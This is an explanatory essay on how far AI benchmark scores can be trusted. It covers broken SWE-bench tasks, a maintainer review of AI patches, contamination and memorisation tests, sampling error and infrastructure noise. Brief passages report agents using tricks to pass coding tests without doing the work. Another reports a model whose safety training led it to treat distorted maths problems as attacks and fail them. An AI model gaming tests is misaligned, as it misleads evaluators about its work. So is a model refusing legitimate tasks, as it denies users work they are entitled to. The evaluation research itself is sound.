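Weak tests can't explain every pass on a broken task. By the engineers' count, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks, so at least 36 of them had some other main fault. An agent can pass an overly strict test by making the same choice as the original developer, because models have learned the conventions programmers follow. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests require an unstated detail, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message, and nearly all the top agents passed them. An agent may also find a missing requirement in nearby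 code, or reproduce the developer's fix from its training data.

Nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the 80.3 percent without the broken tasks, because OpenAI published its conclusion without saying which tasks it had judged broken. Ganhotra (2026) criticises this in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* and wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail that lists the hidden requirements and gives a second score for any cleaner subset. Others have started to repair the benchmark. One group gathered 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102 of them, 75 of those because their tests were too narrow. A successor, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), also includes defences against tricks that agents had used to pass without doing the work.

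### Names that nobody told the agent

An unfair test distorts a comparison between models less if it is equally unfair to all of them. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, checked this in October with a program that lists the function names, file locations and exact values each scored test in a benchmark depends on, and identifies which of them an agent could not have known.

Ding applied it to SWE-Milestone, which grades long projects in 98 steps called milestones. In 25 of these, at least one test depends on a name or location that the description doesn't give and the agent can't infer. Ding then compared separately built parts of the projects across 35 published runs. Parts with such a test failed 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for comparable parts without one. To confirm that the names were responsible, Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference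 solution and left the rest of the developer's code unchanged. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

The ranking of the agents still held when Ding removed the affected tests. But scores within individual projects shifted, and the affected tests favoured agents that reproduce the original developers' names. Unstated names are therefore a smaller problem for the data team when it chooses between two models than when it estimates how much work either can do.

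That reassurance may not extend to other faults. In *SWE-ABS*, stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 agents. The top scores on Verified are close together, so a correction of a few points can easily change the ranking.

Ding also examined four other benchmarks. In those whose task descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, a third or more of the tasks had the problem. Almost no tasks had it in the benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to go with their tests.

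Benchmark builders can fix the problem by telling agents the missing names, but they can easily tell them too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a project from IBM, tested several kinds of hint on 68 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One task is to write a function that detects which language and regional settings a machine supports, and add it to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. A minimal hint gives the function's name, its file and the inputs it takes. A full hint is thirteen times as long and includes the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, which leaves the agent much less to work out.

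GPT-5.6 Luna solved 55.9 percent of the tasks with no hints and 73.5 percent with minimal hints. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a weaker model, solved 10.3 percent with no hints, 29.4 percent with minimal hints and 72.1 percent with full hints. Each model had only one attempt per task, so small differences mean little, but DeepSeek's gain of more than 40 points between minimal and full hints is too large to dismiss. The full hints imitate the requirements that SWE-Bench Pro's builders wrote by hand. A language model wrote these hints after seeing the reference solution, so they may reveal more than the handwritten requirements do.

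### What maintainers would merge

Code may do what someone asked and still not be code that anybody wants to keep. The best evidence comes from a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. METR asked maintainers of real projects to review AI-written changes as they would any other pull request.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. SWE-bench's tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed the other 31, which METR included to check whether the tests had rejected correct work.

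The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. METR didn't tell them who or what had written it. They had to either accept the patch or request changes and give their main reason for doing so. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the code had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the models' patches to be accepted.

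Reviewers disagree, and a strict one might reject good code no matter who wrote it. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had all merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. All of the human changes pass the tests, so the automatic scores needed no adjustment.

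After adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that whatever led the maintainers to reject a third of the human changes affected AI-written ones in the same proportion. Some of those rejections may reflect standards that have risen since the original merge, and a maintainer may also have approved an old change because they recognised it. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Because pytest had only one reviewer, it is impossible to tell whether the models did worse on that project or the reviewer was stricter.

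### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Changes in the first two groups passed the tests despite being wrong, and the maintainers caught them by reading the code.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

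Most of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments can't come from rejections over minor problems. METR also asked the maintainers how far each change had got towards something they could merge, and tried counting every change rated above 80 percent as a success. About 85 percent of the human changes met this standard. The models' success rates were still roughly half their test scores.

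METR also used the scores to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when tests judged the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are uncertain because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, but METR is confident that the tests overstate models' ability by a lot. It is much less sure of its finding that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic ones. That difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison is limited to models that were the best at their release.

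### How far the maintainer study reaches

The study's main limitation is that each model had a single attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors normally get a list of complaints, fix them and try again. METR says it has not shown a basic limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The study measured what happens when someone submits an agent's first answer unchanged. A programmer who sent the code back once or twice would probably get a more usable version, though it would take some extra time.

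The study also treats every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To support this, METR checked the 31 failed changes, which came from 27 tasks, and found a valid change in only one task. However, it had not chosen those changes at random, and both OpenAI's audit and Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that false fails are more common than that. This would make the true gap smaller than 24 points but probably not eliminate it. The largest correction that Aggarwal and Hu found for a top-30 submission was 12 percent. If maintainers had accepted an additional 12 percent of all the changes, the adjusted scores would rise by about 18 points.

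An earlier review by METR (2025) of an agent's work on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects points the same way. The agent's code often worked, but nobody could easily use it as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The tasks were much bigger than those in the later study, with the human versions changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in METR's sample from Verified. But METR's own staff reviewed the work, and they covered only one model.

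The newest model in the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with the models of late 2026, which may well write cleaner code. The 24-point gap is evidence that code can pass tests much more often than maintainers would merge it, but subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would be a mistaken way to estimate its merge rate.

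### Grading for acceptance

Having maintainers read hundreds of changes is too slow for routine testing, so researchers have tried to build some of the maintainers' standards into benchmarks. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) has 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects, built around comments that reviewers left on real pull requests. Each task has one set of tests for whether the repair works and another for whether it respects the reviewer's constraint.

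Agents running on four models produced 644 repairs that worked, but 221 of them (34 percent) broke the constraint. Li had given the agents the constraints along with the task, so this result is more worrying than a failure to guess a project's unwritten rules. But automatic tests can cover only the constraints that a computer can check. A maintainer's view that a function is confusing, or that the project doesn't need the feature, is much harder to turn into a test.

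Another approach replaces the tests with written criteria for each task, drawn up after studying the project's code. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Django, which can apply a default sort order to database query results. The task was to stop the default order from affecting how Django groups results. One patch did this and passed every test the benchmark specifies, but it caused a fault in queries where the programmer had explicitly asked for an order. A criterion about explicit ordering exposed the fault. Such criteria can cover behavior that the original developer never tested, but only if someone thinks to include it.

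Some companies have begun to publish how AI-written changes fare in daily use. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at the financial data company Bloomberg that proposes small improvements to existing code. In its first three months with one team, it opened 39 pull requests, and the team accepted 32 of them (82 percent). Most fixed style-checker violations, and others added tests or deleted unused code. The maintainers in METR's study were judging bug fixes, which leave far more room for a wrong decision, so comparing the two acceptance rates reveals little about which agent is better. A team member at Bloomberg also started each repair by hand, because the team wanted to control how many AI-written changes it had to review. Few benchmarks measure the time people spend reviewing.

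## Whether a score reflects ability or memory

In one MATH problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12, and a model passes if it gives that as its final answer. The data team's third premise is that such a model could also solve a new problem of the same kind, but that depends on whether it worked out the answer or remembered it.

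The model may have stored the answer along with the wording, as Codex seems to have done with some of the numpy-100 exercises. Its pass is then no evidence that it can solve any other problem. Or it may have seen the problem and its solution in training and retained only the trick of counting by the middle person, not the exact text. It then has to work out the rest of the solution itself, and the pass overstates its ability by an unknown amount. Both are effects of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data.

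Practice on similar problems is less of a worry. A model that has learned from thousands of seating problems can solve new ones. Its score misleads only people who expect the skill to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of work. Training a model to follow the test's format, such as putting a simplified fraction in a box, can raise its score without making it better at mathematics. This mainly distorts comparisons with models that haven't had the same training.

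A model that has learned Pandas from StackOverflow can apply that skill to new tables, so it is much more useful to the data team than a model that has memorized the accepted answers to DS-1000 questions.

### The partial-prompt test

Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders look for traces of it in what a model writes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginnings of benchmark problems to see whether they could supply the endings. The test has four steps:

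1. Cut each problem off after 60 percent of its length.
2. Give the model the beginning as plain text, and let it continue with the most probable next token each time.
3. Compare the continuation with the missing 40 percent, and count only exact matches.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the right answer to the full problem.

The researchers also gave the models shorter and longer beginnings of problems. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the rest of the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Given the same opening, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question about divisors.

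The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60 percent.

| Problems | Number | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| University problems collected for Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

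Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems without seeing their endings, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, it did so for 2 percent.

These results are hard to explain without contamination, but they don't mean Qwen2.5 is a weak model. Wu and colleagues found that it also did better than Llama on the new problems when given them in full.

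### What this did to claims about reinforcement learning

In 2025, researchers reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. Llama gained little or nothing from the same training. Some people took this as a sign that a model could learn to reason better with hardly any correct feedback.

Wu and colleagues argued instead that training had made it easier for Qwen to recall answers it already held. Part of the gain also came from the question format. Qwen's base model did much worse on questions in chat format than in plain text, and much of the apparent improvement from training only brought its score back up to the plain-text level.

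To test their explanation, they generated random arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with 5 steps and, in a separate run, on 700 with 10 steps. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and eventually did better than the original model's best of 16 tries. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse.

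This is good evidence against learning from random rewards, but the comparison with MATH-500 is imperfect. The arithmetic problems have no story to interpret, their answers can run to many decimal places, and the training gave partial credit for near misses. New contest problems would have been a closer match. Still, a higher MATH-500 score from a Qwen2.5 model is no longer enough to show that a training method improves reasoning.

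### Endings that a model can guess

A model can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete if the test reveals the first 80 percent of the problem. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this produces a false positive, where a model appears to remember a problem it can't have seen.

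Anand gave seven open models the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. When given 80 percent of a problem's text, the models completed it exactly 8.6 percent of the time. The rate was 6.2 percent on AIME 2026 alone, even though it is newer than all seven models. When given 40 or 60 percent of the text, they completed none of the problems exactly, which supports the cut-off that Wu and colleagues used for their main result.

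Some researchers use a looser rule that flags a problem if the model's continuation of the truncated text overlaps heavily with the original. Even with the overlap threshold at 60 percent, this rule flagged at most 6.7 percent of the AIME problems, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it flagged 31.5 percent of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer missing words, which make up more than a third of the benchmark, but only 5.5 percent of those with at least 25. The problems collected for Minerva have longer endings, which may be one reason models rarely complete them.

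To separate memory from guesswork, Anand compared different models' completions of the same problem. A problem's original ending was probably guessable if models from other families also came close to it. When Anand counted only the endings that other families missed, the share of flagged MATH-500 problems fell from 22.6 to 11.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to 1.6 percent or less for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. The results therefore still suggest that Qwen2.5 memorized some problems. Anand did not retest Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five other models completed only 1.2 to 3.0 percent of MATH-500 exactly, so guessing can't account for much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6 percent completion rate.

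The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made some of its small R1 models by training Qwen2.5-Math models further on R1's solutions. The 7-billion-parameter one completes only 2.6 percent of MATH-500 problems exactly, although it started from a model that completed 54.6 percent. It may have lost the exact wording but kept some of the benefit of having seen the problems, though Anand says this is not proven. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 83.9 percent on MATH-500 was made in a similar way, so memory may have contributed to that score too.

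Other detection methods can give very different results. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used CoDeC, which places other problems from the same benchmark before the one being tested. Examples in the same style normally make a new text more predictable to a model. If they make it less predictable, CoDeC counts the problem as memorised. It flagged 45.9 percent of MATH for Qwen3-4B and 51.2 percent for a small Llama model, although other models from these two families show almost no sign of memorisation in the partial-prompt test.

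CoDeC also flagged 14.9 percent of MATH for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the benchmark, so some of its flags are false. A text can also be familiar to a model that can't produce the answer, so Senatorov and colleagues go too far in concluding that models can solve much of the MATH test set by recall.

### Altered versions of MATH problems

Another way to test for memorization is to alter the problems, as in the numpy-100 experiment. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 level-5 MATH problems, changing the wording as little as possible while making sure the answer was different.

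The simple version can be solved the same way as the original. For example, if twelve people sat at the table instead of ten, the same count would give 12/220, or 3/55. The hard version needs a different, more difficult method. In the hard version of the table problem, the three people present in a set order, and the second presenter must have sat next to both of the others. The person seated between the other two presents second in only a third of the possible orders, so the answer falls from 1/12 to 1/36.

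Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the condition as requiring only that all three sit together, and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
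| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Most of the 18 models in the study scored slightly lower on the simple versions than on the originals, though the reasoning models of the time lost almost nothing. Huang and colleagues found that the losses came mainly from problems in MATH's public training set, which developers are free to train on. Of the 279 originals, 164 come from that set and 115 from the test set. Averaged over all 18 models, the simple changes lowered scores by 4.2 points on the training problems and 0.1 points on the test problems.

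MetaMath-13B is the extreme case. It solved 32.3 percent of the original training problems but 7.3 percent of their simple versions. On test problems, it solved 5.2 percent of the originals and 7.8 percent of the simple versions.

Published MATH scores come from the test set, so memory of the exact problems probably added little to most of these models' scores. However, comparing results on the training and test sets can't rule out memorization in a model that has seen both. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did equally well on the original training and test problems, but lost points on the simple versions of both.

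Scores fell far more on the hard versions, but these are also harder by design, so Huang and colleagues examined the mistakes. They read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memory, usually because the model had applied the original method without checking that it still worked. Showing models the original problem and its solution first corrected many of the larger models' errors on the hard versions but caused nearly as many new ones. A familiar example can evidently mislead a model, but 20 solutions per model are too few to estimate how often this happens.

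### Grade-school problems and the argument about reasoning

Two earlier studies that did much to shape this debate both used GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, known as GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, and nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did at least somewhat worse. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems, which suggests that some of those problems were in their training data.

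The leading models showed hardly any gap. They may have had cleaner training data, or been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues think ability is the more likely explanation, because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the contaminated models could solve new problems. Phi-2 did 6 percent worse on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

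Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on these. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, fell from 87.0 to 79.1 percent. The researchers suggested that language models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

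They also added irrelevant details to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such details added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. School problems seldom include numbers that the solver doesn't need, so the models seem to have learned from them to use every number given. That habit would matter in real work, where much of the information in an email or a spreadsheet is irrelevant.

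The objections to *GSM-Symbolic* mostly concern the changed names and numbers. Ivanova and colleagues argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that its statistical test was inappropriate because it treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, which they did not accept.

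*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models and accounted for differences in difficulty among the 100 problems. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contain larger numbers than the originals, and once the analysis accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. One of them, Phi-2, showed no significant change when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic.

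But eight significant results out of 20 are many more than chance would produce, and with only 100 original problems the study could easily miss a small effect. For two of the models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. Their results weaken the general claim about language models but leave some evidence of memory in particular models.

The best models in the original study also fit the general claim poorly. GPT-4o scored 94.9 percent on the versions with new names and numbers, against 95.0 on the originals, and o1-mini improved slightly. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested later models on 13 stranger ways of altering AIME problems. Models generally did well when the alterations replaced words but left the text readable. When the text was distorted, the open models' scores dropped sharply, and Qwen3 scored zero on some tests, but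 most of the leading closed models' scores held up.

Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with an average drop of 52 percent. The study attributes this to safety training that led the model to mistake the odd-looking text for an attack, a cause unrelated to memorised answers.

### Separating memory from difficulty

A model may fail an altered problem simply because the new version is harder. *RIDE* (2025) describes a method that deliberately makes problems harder, and even GPT-5 lost points on the harder versions. That drop can't show how much of the original score came from memory.

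Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems in GSM1k were harder for people than those in GSM8K. They gave 15 minutes to 14 people, who on average solved 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier. The team also tested two models trained before GSM8K came out, which couldn't have seen it, and these did about equally well on both sets.

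Researchers can also make the same change to problems a model has seen and to problems it hasn't. Suppose that changing the numbers lowers a model's score from 90 to 75 percent on old problems and from 80 to 72 percent on problems written last week. The model can't have seen the new problems before, so the 8-point drop on them is a reasonable estimate of how much difficulty the change adds. The other 7 points of the 15-point drop on the old problems are probably due to memory.

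The two halves of *MATH-Perturb* allow a rough version of this comparison. On average, the 18 models scored lower on the hard versions than on the originals, by 21.0 points for training problems and 18.2 for test problems. Most of the drop therefore occurred even where the models were less likely to have seen the original. Much of it probably comes from the greater difficulty and from models applying familiar methods where they don't fit.

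### Recalled bug fixes

Coding benchmarks built from public projects are especially prone to contamination, because the reference solution becomes part of the project's code. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it looked for signs that models had memorized the tasks, as well as for faulty tests. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the fix, and up to 15 turns to elicit information about the task from three other models. Another model judged how much information their responses contained beyond what GPT-5 had supplied.

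All three models reproduced details of some tasks. After a short hint about a login function in Django, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact lines the developer had added. Given only the number of another Django task, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the description, the fix and the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy.

The Claude example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer's fix only deleted those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the benchmark or the solution. OpenAI also didn't publish how many tasks it found strong evidence for, so nobody can use the probe to correct a model's score.

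Another case shows more directly how memory can help a model pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, mainly because their tests require things that the descriptions omit. One task requires a new Django parameter called edit_only. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the information that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

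A model that knows Django's release notes is useful to programmers who use Django. But this knowledge helped with the benchmark only because the task asked for a feature that had since been released and documented. When the data team asks for a new feature in its own code, the model can't have seen release notes describing it. In the same probe, OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from it.

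### New, dated and private tests

The simplest remedy is to use problems from a contest held after the model was trained. MathArena tests models on new mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so evaluators can exclude any released before a model's training cutoff. This rules out most direct recall, and the drop in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completions from 20 percent on AIME 2024 to 0 percent on AIME 2025 suggests that it works.

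Testing a model on a new contest doesn't rule out that it has already seen similar problems. According to Anand, MathArena found that versions of several AIME 2025 problems had been online before the contest. The model also keeps any advantage from training on years of problems in the same format, and next year's problems may be easier or harder. The protection against memorization is temporary, because the problems and solutions soon become public. To use a collection of dated problems, evaluators also have to know when a model's training data ends, including the data from later stages of training.

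Private tests can stay useful for longer. Scale AI kept GSM1k unpublished for this reason, but it had to send the questions to developers' servers to test closed models. It thought the developers were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back some extra problems in case they did. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items. OpenAI favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, and acknowledges that these take a lot of resources.

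Software can also generate new problems for every test. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, for example by making the plus sign mean multiplication, so that a memorised sum usually gives the wrong answer. When GPT-5 had to work out the rules from examples, it solved 73.7 percent of the problems with eight examples and 87.7 percent with 512. Models can rely very little on recall in such a test, but it covers only arithmetic with altered rules, which few jobs involve.

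The data team could make a private test from its own finished analyses, which are the kind of problem it works on. If the requests, data and code have never left the company, no model can have learned the answers. Analyses that someone has pasted into a chatbot are less safe, since some providers train on users' conversations.

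## What a difference between two scores shows

A private test made from the data team's own analyses would be relevant and new to the models, but small. Suppose the team collects 40 finished analyses, and model A gets 32 right (80 percent) while model B gets 24 right (60 percent). On another 40 from the same archive, A might have gotten 30 right and B 27. If a different choice of problems would erase A's lead, the team can't use that lead to estimate how much more work A would finish, so it first has to know how large a lead luck alone could produce.

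### Sampling error

The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which it would move if someone drew a new set of similar tasks. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n independent tasks it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 of these combined standard errors on either side of the difference.

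*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the 10.8-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro to study developers' output. The two models' scores on the 731 public tasks, 80.0 and 69.2 percent, have standard errors of 1.48 and 1.71 points, which combine to 2.26. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.4 points, so the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 6.4 to 15.2 points. A lead this large is very unlikely to be luck.

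For the team's 40 analyses, the same formula gives an interval from 0.4 to 39.6 points. Model A is probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models attempted the same tasks. Models tend to fail the same hard tasks, so comparing them task by task usually gives a narrower interval. If A alone solved 110 of the 731 tasks and B alone solved 31, the gap would still be 10.8 points, but the interval would shrink to between 7.7 and 13.9. This comparison requires task-by-task results, and leaderboards often publish only the totals.

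If two models each score around 80 percent on 500 tasks, their scores have to be about five points apart before a confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the totals, excludes zero, and many of the gaps people argue about are smaller than that.

Part of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same system would differ by more than four points about one time in twenty. Averaging several runs reduces this error, but not the error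 that comes from having a limited number of tasks.

Adding tasks doesn't reduce every kind of error either. If 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated, adding thousands more of the same quality would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove the error caused by broken tasks.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. DS-1000's 1,000 items come from only 451 StackOverflow questions, so a model that misunderstands one question may fail several items. If all versions of a question always passed or failed together, the benchmark would hold at most as much information as 451 independent items, and the margin of error on a score of 80 percent would be at least 3.7 points instead of 2.5. Results do vary between versions, since difficult rewrites more than halved Codex-002's score on the items concerned. If the correlation between versions were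 0.5 and every question had the same number of versions, the 1,000 items would hold as much information as about 620 independent ones.

### The computer and the harness

Companies run coding agents inside containers, which are sealed-off computing environments with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment in which engineers changed only those limits. They ran it after noticing that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing system.

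The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated it as a hard ceiling and shut down any container that went over it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system was more lenient. The engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from the strict ceiling to no ceiling. Removing the ceiling cut system failures from 5.8 to 0.5 percent and raised the score by 6 points.

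Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mainly reduced crashes and hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while system failures fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent was solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing the usual data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so which approach looks better depends on how much memory the machine has.

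The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing power. With five times the memory, the score on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are documented and matched. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0.

Changing the harness can reverse a ranking. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 66.1 percent when both use the Terminus 2 harness. When each uses its own developer's harness, Opus 4.7 leads 68.9 to 65.8. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores almost the same in both harnesses.

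Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and fixed them, which led to version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the agents' order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order).

### Equal scores, unequal cost

Models with the same score can differ in speed by enough that a team would notice at once. Gunawan and Amien (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Software Engineering Tasks*, gave 11 models five jobs (three coding tasks, a blog post and a research report). GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both scored 9 out of 10, but GPT-4o averaged 33 seconds per job and Qwen3-VL averaged 732. The four models with perfect scores had averages ranging from 44 to 355 seconds.

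In one task, a stock-control program could sell more items than it had when several customers bought at once. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both got the top grade for fixing it. GPT-5.1 took 18.8 seconds and three tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command), while Gemini 3 Flash took 625 seconds and 917 calls, many of them in loops that repeated the same steps. Each model had one attempt at each task, so Gemini 3 Flash's run may have been unusually bad, and some of the slower models may have been on slower servers.

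Models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in cost. In the DS-1000 results from AstaBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are 0.2 points apart, but Gemini costs about five times as much per item. For a team that runs thousands of requests a week, the difference in cost matters more than 0.2 points.

### Why scores rise and fall together

The best argument for taking benchmarks seriously is that models that do well on one tend to do well on others, including those that test quite different things. If each score measured only familiarity with one set of problems, there would be little reason to expect this. Statisticians try to explain the pattern with a small number of hidden quantities, called common factors.

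Here are invented scores for four models on three tests.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32 | 12 | 51 | −2 |
| Q | 36 | 33 | 54 | −1 |
| R | 64 | 63 | 64 | +1 |
| S | 68 | 72 | 71 | +2 |

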